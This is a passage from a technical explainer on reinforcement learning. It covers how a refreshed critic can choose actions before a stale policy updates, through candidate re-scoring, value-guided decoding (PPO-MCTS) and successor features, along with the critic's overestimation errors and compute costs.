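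### Letting the critic choose at the moment of action

An agent can act on a refreshed critic before its policy changes. In the key room, it only has to compare two Q values. There are too many possible robot movements or sentences to compare them all, so the agent samples a few candidates from the stored policy and chooses the one the critic scores highest, as in the sampling method SfBC.

In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) paired a frozen actor that imitated recorded behaviour with a separately trained critic and tested the pair on 30 simulated robot tasks. With one type of critic, the pair succeeded 68 per cent of the time on average, compared with 48 per cent for an actor trained to follow that type of critic.

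In one of their comparisons, an actor that had trained with its critic for a million steps succeeded on a puzzle task 32 per cent of the time. When the critic chose between two of the actor's proposals, success rose to 64 per cent. The critic thus held useful information that training had not passed on to the actor. But the reward never changed, so this is evidence of poor transfer from critic to actor, not of an obsolete means.

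The benefit depends on the critic's quality. *RynnValue* (2026) reports that re-scoring a frozen robot policy's proposals added 12.5 percentage points with one value model and 5.0 with another. With the better model, the frozen policy came within 5 points of a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

### Value-guided decoding

In language models, the same approach is called value-guided decoding. Developers usually discard PPO's critic after training, but *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) keeps it and uses it to guide the choice of each token.

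Liu and colleagues' method, PPO-MCTS, runs a search of up to 50 simulations before writing each token. The search works much like AlphaZero's, with the language model supplying the probabilities and the critic supplying the values. AlphaZero's search gives untried options a value of zero, but PPO-MCTS gives them the critic's estimate for the text so far. In the earlier example of two moves, this change would cut the wait for the first visit to the new move from about 430 simulations to about 95. Liu and colleagues also flatten the language model's probabilities, which would raise the new move's probability from 1 to 9 per cent and cut the wait to about nine simulations.

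In one test, the model had to continue a negative text in a positive tone. PPO had trained it for 100 steps, using a sentiment classifier as the reward:

| Method | Goal met | Perplexity (lower means more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 52% | 3.57 |
| Critic picks the best of 50 finished texts | 51% | 3.56 |
| Critic scores each next token, without search | 62% | 4.94 |
| PPO-MCTS | 87% | 3.42 |
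| Language model after nine times more PPO steps | 86% | 4.12 |

Searching with the critic met the goal about as often as training for much longer did, and it produced more fluent text. The two also worked well together, with search meeting the goal 96 per cent of the time after four times more PPO steps.

On the opposite task, continuing positive texts in a negative tone, PPO-MCTS raised success from 65 to 91 per cent. But human raters found PPO-MCTS's text less fluent and less relevant to the topic than the language model's own text. On a chatbot task, the average reward rose only from 1.72 to 1.75.

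Liu and colleagues used the same reward for training and for decoding, so they did not test whether a refreshed critic would remove an obsolete means. *MAVIS* (2025) cites research closer to that test, which used a value function to adapt an already aligned model to new human preferences. Such methods re-weight the model's token probabilities, commonly by multiplying each one by exp(Q(a)/β) and rescaling the results. This rule gives the same policy as training to the optimum under a KL penalty. It removes the delay between correcting the critic and changing the policy, but a large β can still preserve the old preference, as it does in training.

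Newer systems make it easier to replace the critic. In *ReST-RL* (2025), the value model trains separately on a frozen language model, so developers could retrain it if the reward changed. *KARL* (2026) finds that a value model with 4 billion parameters is enough to steer a trained agent towards better results. But *KARL*'s search compares two candidate steps at a time, so if the agent proposed the new means 1 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent of pairs would include it.

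Many of these value models also score the steps found by the search as if the old policy will take all the later ones. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026), for example, defines the value of a partial answer as the probability that the base model will complete it safely. A good first step then gets a low value if the model usually goes wrong later, as with the levers behind the door. Looking several steps ahead reduces this problem but does not remove it.

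### Re-scoring stored policies

Another method keeps several old policies and works out what each would earn under the new reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, make this fast by separating what a policy leads to from how much it is worth. They write the reward of each step as

r = φ · w

where φ lists features of the step, such as which lever the agent pulled, and w gives the reward for each feature. The successor features ψ of an action are the discounted totals of φ that the agent expects after taking that action and then following a given policy. They extend the successor representation, which counts expected visits to states. The action's value is then

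Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w

When the reward changes, only w has to change, and the agent can estimate it by regression from a sample of rewards.

To choose an action, the agent computes Q for every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in that list:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s,a) · w

This is generalized policy improvement. The agent makes the choice afresh in each state, so it can combine parts of different policies.

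In the example with the button and the door, the new rewards are 0.3 for the button, 0 for the red lever and 1 for the green lever. Suppose that the agent has also kept an older policy that always pulls green:

| First action and policy followed afterwards | Button | Red | Green | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Door, then current policy | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
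| Door, then stored green-lever policy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The agent immediately goes through the door and pulls green, with no policy update. Without the stored policy, it would press the button, even though it would pull green if someone placed it in front of the levers. Re-scoring therefore works for chained decisions only if some stored policy already handles the later steps well.

Barreto and colleagues prove that if every estimated Q is within ε of the truth, the combined policy falls short of the best stored policy by at most

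2ε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows a shortfall of 2, which is more than the total reward in the button example. With exact values there is no shortfall, but the guarantee is weak if every stored policy is poor. A second theorem bounds the gap to the best possible policy, and that bound grows with the distance between the new reward weights and the nearest old ones.

The method was tested in a simulated set of four rooms, where the agent collected some kinds of objects and avoided others. The rewards changed every 20,000 steps, creating 250 tasks in all. The agent earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies, which in turn earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The experiment shows faster adaptation to new rewards, but none of these agents had a separate actor, so it does not measure how much policy lag the method would remove.

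*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extended the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly. More recent work keeps the basic idea. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes evaluating a policy on a new task by updating only w, and *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still scores stored policies.

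Other versions use a single network for many policies. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) describes one that takes a description of the policy as an extra input. According to *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026), methods based on successor features can produce a near-optimal policy for a new task without further training or planning.

All of this works when the reward changes. But unlocking the box changes what an action leads to, so the successor features themselves go out of date and the agent has to relearn them.

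### When the critic is wrong

When the critic chooses directly among candidates, its errors directly affect the choice. The more candidates it compares, the more likely it is to pick one it overrates. If all candidates are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's estimate is too high on average by about one standard deviation with 4 candidates and about two with 32.

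In the tests by Lin and colleagues, success on a block-moving task rose from 5 per cent with one candidate to 77 per cent with four, then fell to 62 per cent with 32. They suggest that larger samples contain more unusual actions, which the critic often overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall when a reward model chose among several answers to school mathematics problems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that such selection leads to reward hacking when there are many answers to choose from.

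This is a problem when a means becomes obsolete, because the policy may rarely propose the new one. The block-moving agent did best with four candidates, but if a policy proposes the new means 1 per cent of the time, four candidates would include it only about 4 per cent of the time. Lin and colleagues name missing or very rare good actions as the method's main limitation.

The usual remedies have a similar drawback because they penalize or avoid unusual outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of atypical answers. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) keeps the output close to the original model, because searching for reward alone can lead to unnatural text. But an action that the policy has nearly abandoned also looks unusual, so these methods could reject the new means along with the errors.

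The critic may also have little evidence about actions the old policy never took, so its values for them can be misleading. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in a simulated maze, predicted values rose as the training data became scarcer or poorer, while actual returns stayed low. A safeguard should therefore have the agent try the neglected means before relying on the critic's values to choose between them. Unlike an agent that keeps learning, one trained on a fixed dataset cannot use the result of a bad choice to correct it.

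### The cost of each decision

Search takes extra compute at every decision, whereas a policy update takes it only once. Liu and colleagues estimate that their method is about 2S times slower than ordinary decoding, where S is the number of simulations per token. With S = 50, it is about 100 times slower, although reusing parts of the search tree reduces the slowdown. With 10 simulations, success on the positive task was 79 per cent instead of 87.

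Choosing among a few complete actions takes much less computation. In the block-moving task, Lin and colleagues measured 0.31 milliseconds per decision for the actor alone and at most 0.52 when the critic chose, because the computer generates all the candidates in parallel. A large language model that wrote several long answers for each request would need far more computation.

### Choosing a remedy

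The alternatives all change the policy itself, and each leaves different problems unsolved:

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic picks among the policy's proposals | The delay, once the critic is right | Computation at every decision | Actions the policy never proposes; errors in the critic |
| Re-scoring stored policies | The delay after a change in reward | Storing and evaluating several policies | Changes in what actions lead to; tasks that no stored policy handles well |
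| More policy updates | A preference that is already fading | Lost reward while the old means persists | States that no update reaches; a KL penalty that protects the old means |
| Faster update rules | Much of the delay for rare actions | Noisier updates, or no account of how much better an action is | Errors in the critic |
| Resetting the policy | Preferences learned since the reset point | Useful skills learned since then | Habits already in the earlier policy; new faults in the reward |
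| Distilling again | A student's outdated choices | A corrected teacher and new training data | Anything the teacher still gets wrong |

Training a policy for longer can make it worse, even on a repaired reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained policies on their repaired rewards for longer than the repair process had. Performance held steady or improved in traffic control and pandemic planning, but eventually got worse in a task that involved giving insulin to a simulated patient. With some competing methods, small changes in the reward caused large changes in performance. An experimenter should therefore repeat the behavioural test after each revaluation and include behaviour that was not meant to change.

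A safeguard can also combine remedies by letting the critic choose actions immediately after the revaluation while the policy trains to copy those choices. In the key room, copying a corrected teacher took about 28 updates. Until then, the agent may behave correctly only because the critic is choosing, so the experimenter has to repeat the test with the policy acting alone. If the agent goes back to fetching the key, the critic must keep choosing until further training has changed the policy.
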